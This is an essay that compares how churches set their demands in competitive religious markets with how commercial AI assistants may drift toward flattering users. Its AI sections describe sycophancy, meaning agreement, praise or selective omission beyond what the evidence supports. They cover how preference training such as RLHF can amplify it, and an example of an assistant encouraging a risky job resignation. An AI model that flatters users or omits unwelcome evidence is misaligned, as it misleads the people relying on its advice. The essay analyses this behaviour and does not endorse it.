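# Audience demand and the drift of AI systems toward comforting beliefs

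## What it means for a market to supply comforting beliefs

A comforting belief is one that is pleasant to hold whether or not it is true, such as reassurance about the future, praise of one's own work or confirmation of what one already thinks. People get such beliefs from friends and family, but also from organisations that depend on keeping an audience. Churches compete for members who can join, switch or leave, and the companies behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini compete for users who can do the same. Both kinds of supplier make claims that the audience cannot easily check, so both may gain from drift, which means gradually moving what they say toward what the audience likes to hear. Candour means saying what the evidence supports even when the listener would rather hear something else.

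Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she should quit her job to sell a kitchen tool she has invented. Nobody has tested the tool, she has no orders, and her savings would last eight months. The assistant could please her by praising her courage, calling the idea promising and offering to draft her resignation letter. A better-supported answer would be that nothing she has described shows whether strangers will buy the tool, and that she could find out by selling fifty of them at weekends before she resigns. Both answers can be warm, fluent and full of practical detail. She asked because she did not know, so she is badly placed to tell which advice is better, and she will probably enjoy the first answer more.

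### Why a pleasant error can pay

In standard economic theory, a belief is useful only for the decisions it improves, and extra information never hurts because a person can ignore it. Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, drop that assumption and treat beliefs as goods that people consume and assets that they invest in. They give two reasons why someone might value a belief beyond its accuracy. One is emotional, since people feel better when they are hopeful or think they are talented. The other is practical, because confidence helps people persist with long projects and convince others. An inventor who overrates her chances may work harder on her invention, and pitch it better, than she would with an accurate estimate.

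Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, put the emotional reason into a model. At every moment a person's happiness includes the pleasure of looking forward to later outcomes, and she calculates that pleasure with the probabilities she believes in. Her actions follow from the same beliefs, but the world pays out according to the true probabilities. The beliefs that serve her best are those that maximise

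W = E[(1/T) · Σ Ê_t(U)],

where U is her lifetime utility, Ê_t is her expectation at time t under her own beliefs, the sum runs over the T periods of her life, and the outer E averages over what really happens. Optimism raises the inner terms and worsens the decisions that feed into U. Brunnermeier and Parker find that a small optimistic bias typically brings a gain in proportion to the bias, while the cost of worse decisions is only of second order, which means that it grows roughly with the square of the bias. For small errors the gain is therefore larger.

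Suppose the inventor's tool has a true chance of success of 10 percent, and she keeps her job while she develops it. Each percentage point of excess optimism makes the months of waiting more enjoyable, an improvement she would value at $60. It also leads her to spend $200 more on development than the sum that would maximise her expected profit. Slight overspending costs little because expected profit barely changes near that sum. Suppose the expected loss in dollars is the square of the overspending, divided by 20,000.

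| Chance she believes in | Overspending | Value of the hope | Expected loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (accurate) | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 15% | $1,000 | $300 | $50 | +$250 |
| 25% | $3,000 | $900 | $450 | +$450 |
| 40% | $6,000 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $0 |
| 50% | $8,000 | $2,400 | $3,200 | −$800 |

On these numbers, she does best believing she has a 25 percent chance, two and a half times the true figure. But this result assumes she can adjust her spending gradually, whereas she either quits her job or keeps it. Suppose she will quit once she puts the chance at 30 percent, and that quitting at the true odds costs her $20,000 in expectation. She is still better off if an answer raises her estimate to 25 percent, but if it raises her estimate to 30 percent, she gains hope worth $1,200 and loses more than $20,000.

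Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people have some protection against this. They may start with a rosy view and think harder about correcting it when more is at stake. Weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds, for example, make very accurate predictions. The model also limits optimism, since someone can overrate a lottery ticket but cannot believe she will win without holding one. Still, in the model the same person enjoys the hope and suffers the consequences, while the company behind the assistant is an outside supplier of hope. It can keep its customer while she is hopeful, and it loses nothing when the tool fails to sell unless she blames the advice and leaves.

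There is good evidence that people protect pleasant beliefs. Bénabou and Tirole point to people at risk of Huntington's disease or HIV who refuse free, accurate and anonymous tests, and to experiments in which subjects defended their beliefs about their own intelligence and looks against objective feedback. Education does not reliably help. Bénabou and Tirole describe studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues in which the people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy reasoned better than others about neutral questions, but were more prone to self-serving rationalisation about climate change and gun control. Bénabou and Tirole call religion the leading form of valued belief because it typically offers both comfort and self-discipline.

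### Tone, reassurance, agreement and falsehood

The pleasant answer to the inventor combines several things that often go by one name. One is a kind tone, which the supported answer can have too. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave all their assistants the same instructions on tone and conversational style. The instructions for the sycophantic assistant, the neutral one and, in two of the studies, a challenging one differed only in how to respond to the participant's views.

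Reassurance addresses feelings. Telling the inventor that most people would be nervous before such a decision is reassuring and probably true, but telling her that everything will work out offers comfort in place of evidence. Agreement with a stated view is harmless when the view is right, but suspect when the assistant agrees *because* she stated it. One way to check is to ask the same question with the opposite opinion attached and see whether the answer changes. A false claim may also have nothing to do with pleasing the user. An assistant that overstates the market for kitchen tools may simply have bad information. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) counts as sycophancy agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys, and excludes errors that arise without any such signal.

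None of the four is by itself sycophancy, which is an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or praise the user beyond what the evidence supports. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic only when three conditions hold: the user gives a cue that invites alignment, the response moves toward the cue, and the move sacrifices independent judgement or appropriate correction. Warmth or agreement alone is not enough. A response can be sycophantic even if every sentence in it is true, for instance if it tells the inventor about five people who grew rich from kitchen gadgets and leaves out everyone who did not.

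Researchers agree on the clear cases of sycophancy but much less on the rest. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviours in them by whether the response defers to the user's position or flatters the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through framing, omission and tone. Open agreement with a checkable error was covered in 44 of the papers, while indirect deference to the user's supposed abilities was covered in only one.

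They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Deference to the user's position averaged 1.13 when it was open and 1.20 when it was implicit, so whether it was open or implicit made almost no difference. The difference was large for behaviour directed at the person, which averaged 1.15 when open and 0.14 when implicit. The open forms included unwarranted praise, which scored 1.74, and the implicit forms included a deferential tone and the omission of hurtful feedback. Individual experts also differed a good deal. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.18, although the reliability of the average over all 106 was 0.96.

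The inventor's case suggests why the boundary is so hard to place. If an assistant leaves out the poor odds, most experts would call the omission sycophantic when it is described as presenting information selectively in favour of her plan, but many would not when it is described as sparing her feelings. Tact is often appropriate, and people do not see it as wholly separate from flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, de Mello and colleagues, 2026) found that perceived sycophancy splits into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, which users mind to different degrees. It also found that sycophancy correlates with empathy.

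A model's sycophancy ranking depends on how sycophancy is defined. In Ye and colleagues' comparison of two benchmarks, Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and acceptance of the user's framing in personal advice. In company documents, as Ye and colleagues read them, OpenAI mainly treats sycophancy as a failure to be an accurate source of information, while Anthropic treats it as a failure of character in a trusted adviser. They find that neither company clearly addresses omission and selective framing, which would cause most of the harm in the inventor's case.

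### How developers train an assistant and earn money from it

Developers first pretrain a large neural network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. This base model can continue an advice column or a business plan, but it does not reliably behave like an assistant. Developers then usually show it examples of good answers.

The next stage is preference optimization, which trains the model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. The developer uses many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, so that the ones people preferred tend to score higher. The mathematics of this fitting, covered later, affects how far a small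 bias can grow. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. A cheaper alternative leaves the model unchanged, generates several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest score.

Shapira and colleagues contrast this with training where a program can check the result, such as by running software tests or verifying a proof. In that kind of training, a reward that favours wrong answers is a mistake in the specification. When people compare replies instead, the reward reflects whatever those people prefer. Someone comparing two replies to the inventor judges them in minutes, perhaps a year before anybody could know whether the tool would sell.

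OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists its sources of revenue as consumer subscriptions, sales to enterprises, usage fees from developers and, most recently, advertising. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a low-cost subscription, but not on its more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages. The system matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, so the inventor might see one for a website builder beneath the advice on her resignation.

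OpenAI says it labels the ads, keeps them separate from the answers and does not let them influence what ChatGPT tells users. During the test it also kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. By the end of August 2026, ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year, and most campaigns used bids per click or bids optimised for outcomes such as a sale. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers and over 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted 83 countries after the same expansion.

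Google has also tested ads in AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine. In December 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind was hiring an engineering director to develop ads for the Gemini app, chosen using context from several messages in a chat. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) describes the plan as a way to offset a slowdown in Google's advertising business.

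### Religion as a market

Economists have studied religion as a market since Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that incentives and competition affect clergy as they do other trades, and who disagreed with David Hume about whether competition among preachers does good or harm. The suppliers are churches and other religious organisations, and the customers are their members and potential members. The product combines worship, teaching, company and practical help with promises about this life and the next, and economists can analyse it without judging whether any doctrine is true. In return, members give money and time and follow the church's rules of conduct. In 1975 Corry Azzi and Ronald Ehrenberg modelled churchgoing as a household's choice of how to divide its time between ordinary activities and religious ones that bring benefits after death. Later work treats much of the product as a club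 good, a benefit that members produce for one another, so each gains when the others take part more. Seabright (2024), in *The Economics of Religious Competition*, describes religions as platforms, which create relationships among people and keep some of the benefits. Customers do switch churches, and he cites research in Ghana in which about a fifth of people had done so within five years.

Religion resembles the assistant's case because its product is hard to check. Economists call something a credence good when buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it, and a promise of salvation is an especially pure example. The inventor's advice is a milder one. She will learn whether the tool sells only after she has resigned, and even then she will not know whether to blame the plan or bad luck. In the meantime she can judge an answer by how it reads and how it makes her feel, much as a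 visitor to a new church can judge the sermon and the welcome. The comparison is weaker when it comes to what is asked of people. Agreeing with an assistant demands almost nothing of a user at the time, whereas a church can ask for a tenth of a member's income and most of her Sundays, and some of the most demanding churches keep their members.

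## How a church chooses its demands when members can leave

Economists who study competition between churches usually place them on a line from lax to strict. A stricter church demands more of its members in belief and conduct, and sets them further apart from others. This is a spatial model, in which each supplier chooses a position on a line and each customer takes the nearest acceptable one. Harold Hotelling introduced such models in 1929 to study competition between firms. *Spatial Models of Religious Market Competition* (McBride, 2019) reviewed 14 papers that apply them to religion, and in ten of those papers the line measured strictness or something close to it.

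### A church that nobody can leave

Pedro Barros and Nuno Garoupa built the first formal model of this kind for churches in 2002. As McBride sets it out, every person has an ideal strictness between 0 and 1, with equal numbers of people at every point. The church must choose a single strictness, s, for all its members. A person with ideal strictness i then gets one of these payoffs:

| Her situation | Her payoff |
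|---|---|
| She belongs to a church stricter than she likes | y − a(s − i) |
| She belongs to a church laxer than she likes | y − b(i − s) |
| She belongs to no church | −i |

Belonging is worth a fixed value y to a member, for instance as company, however strict the church is. She loses a for each unit by which the church is too strict for her, and b for each unit by which it is too lax. Her outside option, joining no church at all, is worse the more devout she is. Someone who wants no strictness loses nothing by staying at home.

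The example below is a calculation from this model and does not describe any real church. It sets a = 2, b = 1 and y = 0.5, so people mind a church that is too strict twice as much as one that is too lax.

Suppose there is one church, the law requires everyone to belong, and the clergy want to maximize their members' total welfare. If they raise s slightly, each member below it loses a per unit and each member above it gains b. The share of members below is s and the share above is 1 − s, so gains and losses balance when a·s = b·(1 − s), which gives s = b/(a + b). If a and b were equal, the clergy would choose 1/2. Here they choose 1/3, because members who find the church too strict lose more per unit than those who find it too lax.

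### What changes once members can leave

Suppose the state stops enforcing membership and the church stays at 1/3. A member whose ideal is 0.8 finds the church too lax and gets 0.033, but she would get −0.8 outside, so she stays. A member whose ideal is 0.05 gets −0.067 in the church and would get −0.05 outside, so he leaves. Members leave if their ideal is below (as − y)/(a + 1), which is 0.056 in this example, so the church loses about 5.6 percent of its members, those with the laxest ideals.

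How the church responds depends on what it is trying to achieve.

| What the church does | Strictness | Share who leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stays where it was | 0.333 | 5.6% |
| Maximizes its members' total welfare | 0.455 (5/11) | 13.6% |
| Maximizes everyone's welfare, including that of people who leave | 0.400 | 10.0% |
| Maximizes the number of members | 0.25 or below | 0% |

A church that wants as many members as possible lowers its demands to keep those who might otherwise leave. Someone with an ideal of 0 gets 0.5 − 2s from belonging and 0 from leaving, so nobody leaves as long as s is at most 0.25. The devout dislike the change, but the church can ignore them because their only alternative is no church at all, so they stay.

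A church that cares about its members' total welfare raises its demands instead. Once the people who found it too strict have left, it no longer has to weigh their discomfort against the wishes of the devout. The total also rises when a member leaves, because his payoff just before leaving is slightly below zero, but this is only part of the explanation. If the church also counted the welfare of those who leave, it would still raise its demands, to 0.40, because people who dislike strictness can now limit their losses by leaving and the devout cannot. With the same population and the same freedom to leave, drift can therefore go in opposite directions depending on the supplier's objective.

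In this example, letting members leave either makes a church that maximizes its members' welfare stricter or changes nothing. McBride's survey instead reports that such a church lowers its strictness whenever y exceeds ab/(a + b), which is 2/3 here. That cannot be right with these payoffs. When y is 2/3, even a person with an ideal of 0 does as well inside a church with strictness 1/3 as outside it, so nobody leaves and the church has no reason to change. When y is 1, the published formula gives a strictness of 1/11, but only because it includes people whose ideal strictness is below zero, and the population has none.

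The correction matters because McBride uses the result to explain history, including a liberalizing trend in monopoly churches once membership becomes voluntary. On the payoffs he gives, that trend occurs only if the church's objective is its number of members or if something outside the model causes it. Real churches probably fall between the two objectives. McBride (2007), in *Religious Pluralism and Religious Participation*, notes that the Amish pursue community goals even when these limit their growth, and that mainline Protestant groups may take religious and social positions knowing they will lose members.

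### New churches and stricter rivals

The devout have no influence over a monopoly church that wants as many members as possible, but they gain some if a new church can open. In McBride's model of entry, every church wants as many members as possible and must attract enough to cover its costs. People dislike too much strictness as much as too little, and membership has no fixed value. Some churches choose how strict to be first, knowing that others can then open at any level of strictness where they see enough unmet demand.

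Suppose a church needs a quarter of a town to survive. In one stable arrangement, three churches stand at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on a strictness scale from 0 to 1. They attract 25, 25 and 37.5 percent of the town, and the remaining 12.5 percent, who want hardly any strictness, stay at home. The church at 0.75 could take members from its neighbour by moving toward the middle. It stays where it is because if it moved to 0.65, a newcomer could open just above it and take nearly everyone who wants a stricter church, which is 35 percent of the town.

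Churches spread further along the line when each one needs fewer members. If k is the share of the population that a church needs, the strictest church stands at 1 − k and the least strict at no more than 2k. For example, if a church needs a tenth of the town, the strictest is at 0.9 and the least strict at 0.2 or below. If a church needs half the town, there may be only one, at 0.5, and a quarter of the people belong to none. Governments can have the same effect by making it harder to start a church. In another of McBride's examples, local leaders tax and harass every church except their own, which they place at 0.625. As a result, 31 percent of the town joins no church, because there is no less strict one to join.

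All these churches care most about having members. If a newcomer values devotion more than size, moderation by an established church can lead to a religious revival. In this model, a church's strictness, s, is the share of their time that members must give. The value people place on religious belief, v, is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people pick up belief from the participation of fellow members. Belonging to a church is then worth v·s, minus s² for the time given up.

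Suppose the established church has a strictness of 0.2, and the rival chooses the strictness that maximizes strictness times membership. The rival's best choice is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4, which attracts everyone whose v is above 0.6. If the established church softens to 0.1, the rival raises its strictness to 0.45 and attracts everyone whose v is above 0.55. The devout now find the established church less attractive, so the rival can ask more of them without losing as many.

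| | Established church at 0.2 | Established church at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's strictness | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Rival's share of the population | 40% | 45% |
| Average time given to religion, with the rival | 24.0% | 24.8% |
| Average time given to religion, without it | 16.0% | 9.0% |

With a rival, the softening raises religious activity slightly instead of cutting it almost in half. An established church that foresees the rival's entry may prefer to become stricter and keep it out. At a strictness of 0.2, the established church leaves the rival a payoff of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If opening a church costs the rival 0.1225, the established church can deter it by moving up to 0.3, where the rival's best payoff is 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, which only covers that cost.

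Latin America and Egypt fit this pattern to some extent. Pentecostal churches, which are much stricter than the Catholic Church that long dominated Brazil, grew from 2.78 percent of Brazil's population in 1980 to 14.5 percent in 2010, and about half of the Pentecostals in one survey had converted from Catholicism. In Egypt, the governments of Nasser and Sadat took control of the religious establishment at Al-Azhar, which softened its positions, and strict Islamic movements grew from the 1970s on. But both countries also had economic hardship, which seems to increase demand for religion by itself, and in Brazil downturns led directly to Pentecostal conversions. These cases therefore can't show how much of the revival came from moderation.

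McBride criticises the spatial models for using strictness as their only dimension, since many people may care as much about worshipping with others like themselves. He also objects that the models treat tastes as fixed, although parents, schools and the churches themselves shape them. A church that slowly changes its members' ideal strictness could drift a long way without anyone noticing.

### Why anyone wants a demanding church

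A spatial model can assume that some people want strictness, but this preference is odd because many believers could join a church that asks less of them and still promises salvation. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, explained why people choose strict churches by treating religion as a club good. People who contribute little can still enjoy the worship and mutual help, and these free-riders lower the quality for everybody else.

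Suppose half of a congregation gives ten hours a month and the other half gives none. Belonging is worth one point for each hour that the average member gives, so it is worth 5 points. The church then forbids alcohol and requires distinctive dress. Committed members lose only 2 points each under the rule, because most of their friends are in the church anyway. Casual members would lose 12, because they have colleagues and drinking companions to lose. Belonging would be worth only 10 points to them even if everyone in the congregation were committed, so they leave. The average rises to ten hours, and the committed members end up with 10 − 2 = 8 points instead of 5, even though the rule does nothing useful in itself.

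The church could try to require the ten hours directly, but commitment is hard to observe. As McBride puts the argument in *Why Churches Need Free-riders* (2014), churches have trouble identifying free-riders but can easily see what people wear, eat and drink. Iannaccone therefore defined strictness, in a 1994 article, by how much a group raises the cost of activities outside it. *The Optimal Level of Strictness and Congregational Growth* (Ferguson, 2014) gives the examples of Orthodox Jews' side curls and yarmulkes and Jehovah's Witnesses' refusal of blood transfusions. Iannaccone wrote that potential members must "participate fully or not at all" (quoted in Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches*, 2008).

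Such rules also change the people who stay. A member who isn't allowed to drink or go dancing has more free evenings, and the church is an obvious place to spend them. Scheitle and Finke likewise argue in *Maximizing congregational resources* that a congregation's requirements do more than screen out its least committed members.

The club argument also explains how strict a church people prefer. McBride writes a member's payoff as R(s) + Z(w, s), where s is the church's strictness, w is the wage the member can earn, R is the religious benefit, and Z is the benefit from the rest of life. R rises with strictness because fellow members contribute more. Z rises with the wage and falls with strictness. People with good opportunities outside the church give up more by joining a strict one, so on average they should prefer laxer churches.

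Some of the evidence fits. Using the General Social Survey of American adults for 1987 to 1989, McBride found that members of strict denominations gave their churches an average of $839 a year, or 3.4 percent of their income, compared with $473, or 2.2 percent, among members of other Protestant denominations and Unitarians. Giving was also more even in the strict group, so large donors accounted for less of the difference than one might expect. In the 1988 survey, members of strict churches gave their church an average grade of 3.19 for its care for their spiritual needs, where 4 is an A, compared with 2.82 among members of other churches. There were exceptions to the pattern in giving, such as Jehovah's Witnesses, a strict denomination whose members reported giving $304 a year, and Presbyterians, who were outside the strict group and reported $722.

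The sociologist Gerald Marwell titled his 1996 comment on Iannaccone *We Still Don't Know If Strict Churches Are Strong, Much Less Why*, and both doubts have some basis. People choose their churches, so the figures on giving cannot show whether strictness makes members generous or generous people like strict churches. *Subsidizing Religious Participation through Groups* (Von der Ruhr and Daniels, 2012) reproduces figures from a 2001 survey in which evangelical and born-again Christians gained 42 percent and Pentecostals 16 percent, while Methodists lost 7 percent. Those figures support Iannaccone. But Mormons did not grow, Episcopalians gained 5 percent despite their lenient church, and the number of people with no religion rose by 23 percent. This looks more like people leaving moderately strict churches for both stricter and less demanding alternatives, including no religion, than like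 a general preference for strictness.

Ferguson found that a prohibition was linked to a congregation's growth only if it matched the views of the people the congregation was likely to recruit, as the spatial model would predict. He first used a national survey of 1,721 Americans to see which prohibitions different Protestants supported. Liberal Protestants were more opposed to premarital sex than people without a religion, but no more opposed to alcohol. He then looked for links between prohibitions and growth in a much larger survey of Protestant congregations. Dean Kelley, who started the debate in 1972, had thought that stricter churches were always stronger, while Iannaccone expected diminishing returns. Ferguson's result favours Iannaccone. It also suggests that a church can't become popular just by making demands that its audience sees no point in.

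The second half of Marwell's title, on why strict churches might be strong, is harder to settle. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, a 2014 paper that shares its main title with Iannaccone's, Raynold points out that under the club theory, members of equally strict churches should have similar incomes if people choose a church mainly by the outside opportunities its rules make them give up. Average household income did fall from $38,000 in liberal denominations to $27,000 in sects, but the standard deviation within each category was at least $20,000. The categories are broad, so this is only weak evidence about any single church, but it suggests that something besides wages affects which church people choose.

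Raynold's own explanation is that strictness helps reduce the risk believers take in relying on a promise of supernatural reward they cannot check. On this view, someone might accept hard rules because they make the promise more credible, even if the other members contributed nothing to her experience. Makowsky (2010), in *A Theory of Liberal Churches*, sees a different gap in the club theory. He argues that it explains strict sects well but is much less able to explain groups that ask for a moderate sacrifice, as a great many churches do.

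### Asking little of newcomers and more later

Megachurches, which are Protestant churches with at least 2,000 attendees a week, seem to contradict the club theory because many of them welcome free-riders. *Examining Megachurch Growth* (von der Ruhr and Daniels, 2010) reports that the number of American megachurches doubled to 1,250 between 2000 and 2005, and that their average attendance rose from 2,279 to 3,585. *The stricter the smaller?* (The Immanent Frame, 2009) describes *Holy Mavericks*, a book on successful evangelical innovators, which rejects the idea that strict churches thrive because they are strict.

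Von der Ruhr and Daniels think there is no real contradiction, because these churches raise their demands over time. Their main example is Rick Warren's Saddleback Church in California. Visitors can attend anonymously, and Warren told them he expected only members to contribute to the collection. He also feared that the church's affiliation with the Southern Baptist Convention would put people off, so he decided to attract them first and teach them about it later. Those who want to join must then commit substantial time and money.

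The paper's model treats a church's early demands as an introductory price, paid in time and effort as well as donations. A church knows whether it would suit people who have drifted away from religion, but they can find out only by attending. Suppose serving a newcomer costs a good church 5 and a bad church 3. The good church suits half of all newcomers, is worth 10 to each of them, and values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. It asks for only 3 at first and loses 2 on every newcomer. The next year it asks for 10 from the half who return, which brings in 0.5 × 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 2.25 per original newcomer and covers the loss. A bad church that copied the low price would just break even, and none of its visitors would come back. If the good church suited only 40 percent of newcomers, it would recover 1.8, which is less than the 2 it lost.

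To test the model, von der Ruhr and Daniels compared 192 megachurches with 14,109 other congregations in a survey from 2000. The megachurches made attendance easier. They held an average of 2.6 services on Sunday mornings, compared with 1.2 elsewhere, and 77 percent offered fitness activities, compared with 18 percent. Yet they also put more emphasis on members' private conduct, averaging 4.0 on a 5-point scale for emphasis on abstaining from premarital sex, compared with 3.2 in other congregations. They also had less trouble finding volunteers. In their 2012 paper, von der Ruhr and Daniels interpret small groups, such as exercise classes that include a prayer, as a subsidy for attendance. A person deciding whether to attend ignores how her presence benefits others and so attends too little, but such a class can give her enough reason to come.

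These comparisons fit the theory, but they don't follow anyone from first visit to membership, which is the process the theory describes. Large churches may simply be able to offer more of everything. McBride cites a survey in which only 46 percent of megachurch attendees took part in the midweek small groups at the centre of church life, so many people seem to stay at the low level of commitment expected of newcomers.

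He argues that all churches need some free-riders because commitment has to be learned. People who attend for a while become familiar with a church's teaching and customs, which makes attending more rewarding and makes them more willing to give. Even strict groups invest in people who may never contribute. Nearly 8 million Jehovah's Witnesses preach door to door each month, and a similar number of people come to meetings without preaching. Mormon bishops direct home visits to members they know contribute little. In his account, strict rules screen out the people least likely to become contributors later, and only ultra-strict groups such as the Amish restrict the investment to their own children.

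### Reading strictness as candour

The line from lax to strict could also represent a range from flattery to candour in an AI assistant. Some users want to hear what the evidence supports, and others mainly want encouragement. Here y is the value they get from the assistant whatever its level of candour, for example because it drafts their letters well. Suppose users mind unwelcome correction more than excessive praise, as in the example with a = 2 and b = 1. A company that wants as many users as possible would then move far enough toward flattery to keep everyone, and the users who wanted more candour would stay for lack of anything better. A company that cared about its users' total welfare might become more candid and accept the loss of some of them. This analogy depends on what users want and on whether a company must give everyone the same level of candour, as a preacher does with a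 sermon, since an assistant can adjust its answers to each user.

The analogy fails because a strict church provides a club good, in which the demands made on one member improve the experience of the others. If an assistant tells a stranger that his business plan is weak, the woman who wants to sell her kitchen tool gains nothing from it. A user who wants only praise also doesn't directly make her answers worse, as half-hearted members of a congregation spoil the singing for the rest. A company therefore has no reason to drive such users away, and the force that keeps some churches strict may be missing. If the company trains the assistant on ratings from people who reward praise, those people may even make its answers to other users more flattering.

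In *The Debate*, Caplan argues that Iannaccone has a theory of group membership rather than of religion, since nearly all of it applies equally to fraternities, chess clubs and football teams. If so, the theory explains little about customers who don't form a group. Colleagues who rely on one another's work with an assistant are a partial exception, because if the assistant flatters one of them instead of correcting a mistake, the mistake affects the others too.

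Without a club good, R has to rise with candour for a reason that doesn't depend on other users. The obvious reason is that accurate advice leads to better decisions, but the inventor may not find out which advice was accurate until her savings are gone. Raynold's account suggests another. If believers take hard rules as a sign that a church can deliver what it promises, users might take an assistant's willingness to disagree as a sign that its praise means something. That would reward candour only if users noticed the disagreement and remembered it when choosing an assistant.

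Strictness is also different from candour. A strict church makes heavy demands on conduct, but it can be very reassuring about everything else. Christianity Today (2009) quotes Iannaccone's description of strict churches as groups that "proclaim an exclusive truth" and shun dissenters. Their members may give up alcohol and a tenth of their income and in return feel certain of salvation. The success of such churches shows that people will make sacrifices for a belief they value, but it is much weaker evidence that they will make sacrifices to have their beliefs corrected.

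New competitors could still protect candour, since a rival can serve the users whom a flattering assistant neglects. Training a leading model from scratch is very expensive, but a small company can build a blunter assistant on top of someone else's model. In McBride's model of churches, though, cheap entry produces churches at every level of strictness, including those that demand the least of their members. Cheap entry among assistants would likewise offer the inventor both a candid assistant and a more flattering one than before, and she would have to know which she needed.

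A company could also copy the megachurches by making its assistant agreeable to new users and more candid once they trusted it. But megachurches have a reason to move people past the agreeable stage, because committed members give money and time that casual visitors do not. The company has less reason to do so, because a subscriber pays the same monthly fee whether or not she has learned to accept criticism.

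## How rivalry can dilute a church's message

In the models above, members know how much strictness they want, and churches compete to supply it. But people also learn from their church what a religious life requires, so a church can change the standard its members judge it by. This danger lay behind the disagreement between David Hume and Adam Smith, and a modern model suggests that either could be right.

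### Paying the clergy to do less

In the *Henry VIII* chapter of his *History of England*, Hume asked which professions a state should pay for. Most tradesmen please individual customers, so the state can leave them alone, and the hope of profit will improve their work. Soldiers and magistrates benefit the state but no customer in particular, so the state has to support them. Hume thought the state should pay the clergy too, even though their followers would gladly pay them, as clients pay lawyers and doctors, because he believed that hard work in religion does harm. A preacher who lives on his followers' gifts will teach them to abhor other sects, look for novelties to stir up their devotion, and choose whatever doctrine "best suits the disorderly affections of the human frame". Fixed salaries would "bribe their indolence", so that the clergy would need to do little more than keep their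 followers from straying.

A salary has this effect only if the clergy cannot earn much more by trying harder. Hume thought the Catholic Church had failed to meet this condition, since it had large revenues of its own but still let each priest enrich himself from voluntary offerings. He described Pope Leo X's sale of indulgences, which promised the remission of sins. Leo gave the proceeds from Saxony to his sister, who sold the right to collect them to a Genoese bishop named Arcemboldi. Augustinian friars had usually preached indulgences in Saxony, but Arcemboldi gave the job to the Dominicans. To prove they deserved the job, the Dominicans exaggerated what an indulgence could do and taught doctrines about it that were new to their listeners. Martin Luther, an Augustinian, began his career as a reformer by attacking these abuses.

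Hume did not always think religious zeal was harmful. Szymkowiak (2017) points out in *Hume on Church Establishments, Secular Politics and History* that in a later volume of the *History*, Hume credits the Independents, a zealous seventeenth-century Protestant movement, with helping to bring toleration and civil liberty to England.

### Hundreds of small sects

In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith quoted Hume's argument at length and accepted part of it. He agreed that clergy who depend on their listeners' gifts work harder than clergy with a secure income. But he doubted that governments had often set up churches for Hume's reason. In his account, a sect usually helped a political party win power and then demanded its share of the spoils. It wanted the government to silence its rivals and pay its clergy, who were tired of humouring the people for a living.

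Smith preferred a state that treated all sects alike. He thought religious zeal was dangerous only where a country had one sect, or two or three large ones. If it had several hundred or several thousand, none would be big enough to disturb the peace. He also hoped the sects would become more moderate. A teacher with more adversaries than friends would have to respect the teachers of other sects, and their mutual concessions might in time leave most of them with a "pure and rational religion". Smith cited Pennsylvania, where the law favoured no sect and people were said to be good-tempered about religion.

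These are separate claims, and Smith relied more on the first. He wrote that numerous small sects would do little harm even without any moderation. But only the second claim answers Hume's worry about doctrine, and Smith's argument for it is incomplete. A preacher with many rivals has a reason to get on with them, but he also has to keep his listeners, and Smith doesn't explain why getting on with rivals should matter more.

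In several of Smith's own examples, rivalry does not dilute a church's message. Smith observed that new sects often won ordinary people's respect by taking austere morals to the point of folly. Where Calvinist parishes elected their own pastors, many of the clergy became fanatics, or pretended to be, to keep their influence over the elections. Smith therefore wanted the state to correct the sects by requiring people to study science and philosophy before entering a profession, and by leaving theatre, music and dancing unrestricted.

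The clergy Adam Smith admired most had modest official incomes. In 1755 the Church of Scotland supported 944 ministers on £68,514, or about £73 each, and differences in pay between posts were usually too small to make flattering a patron worthwhile. Leathers and Raines (1990), in *Adam Smith on Competitive Religious Markets*, object that Smith never explains how voluntary gifts would produce incomes like these. Congregations differ in wealth, and preachers differ in their ability to raise money. A preacher with a wealthy congregation might earn more by easing its guilt about its loose morals, while a less gifted preacher in a poor one might turn to fanaticism and attacks on other sects. In both cases the audience's wishes shape the teaching, though fanaticism isn't comforting in the ordinary sense.

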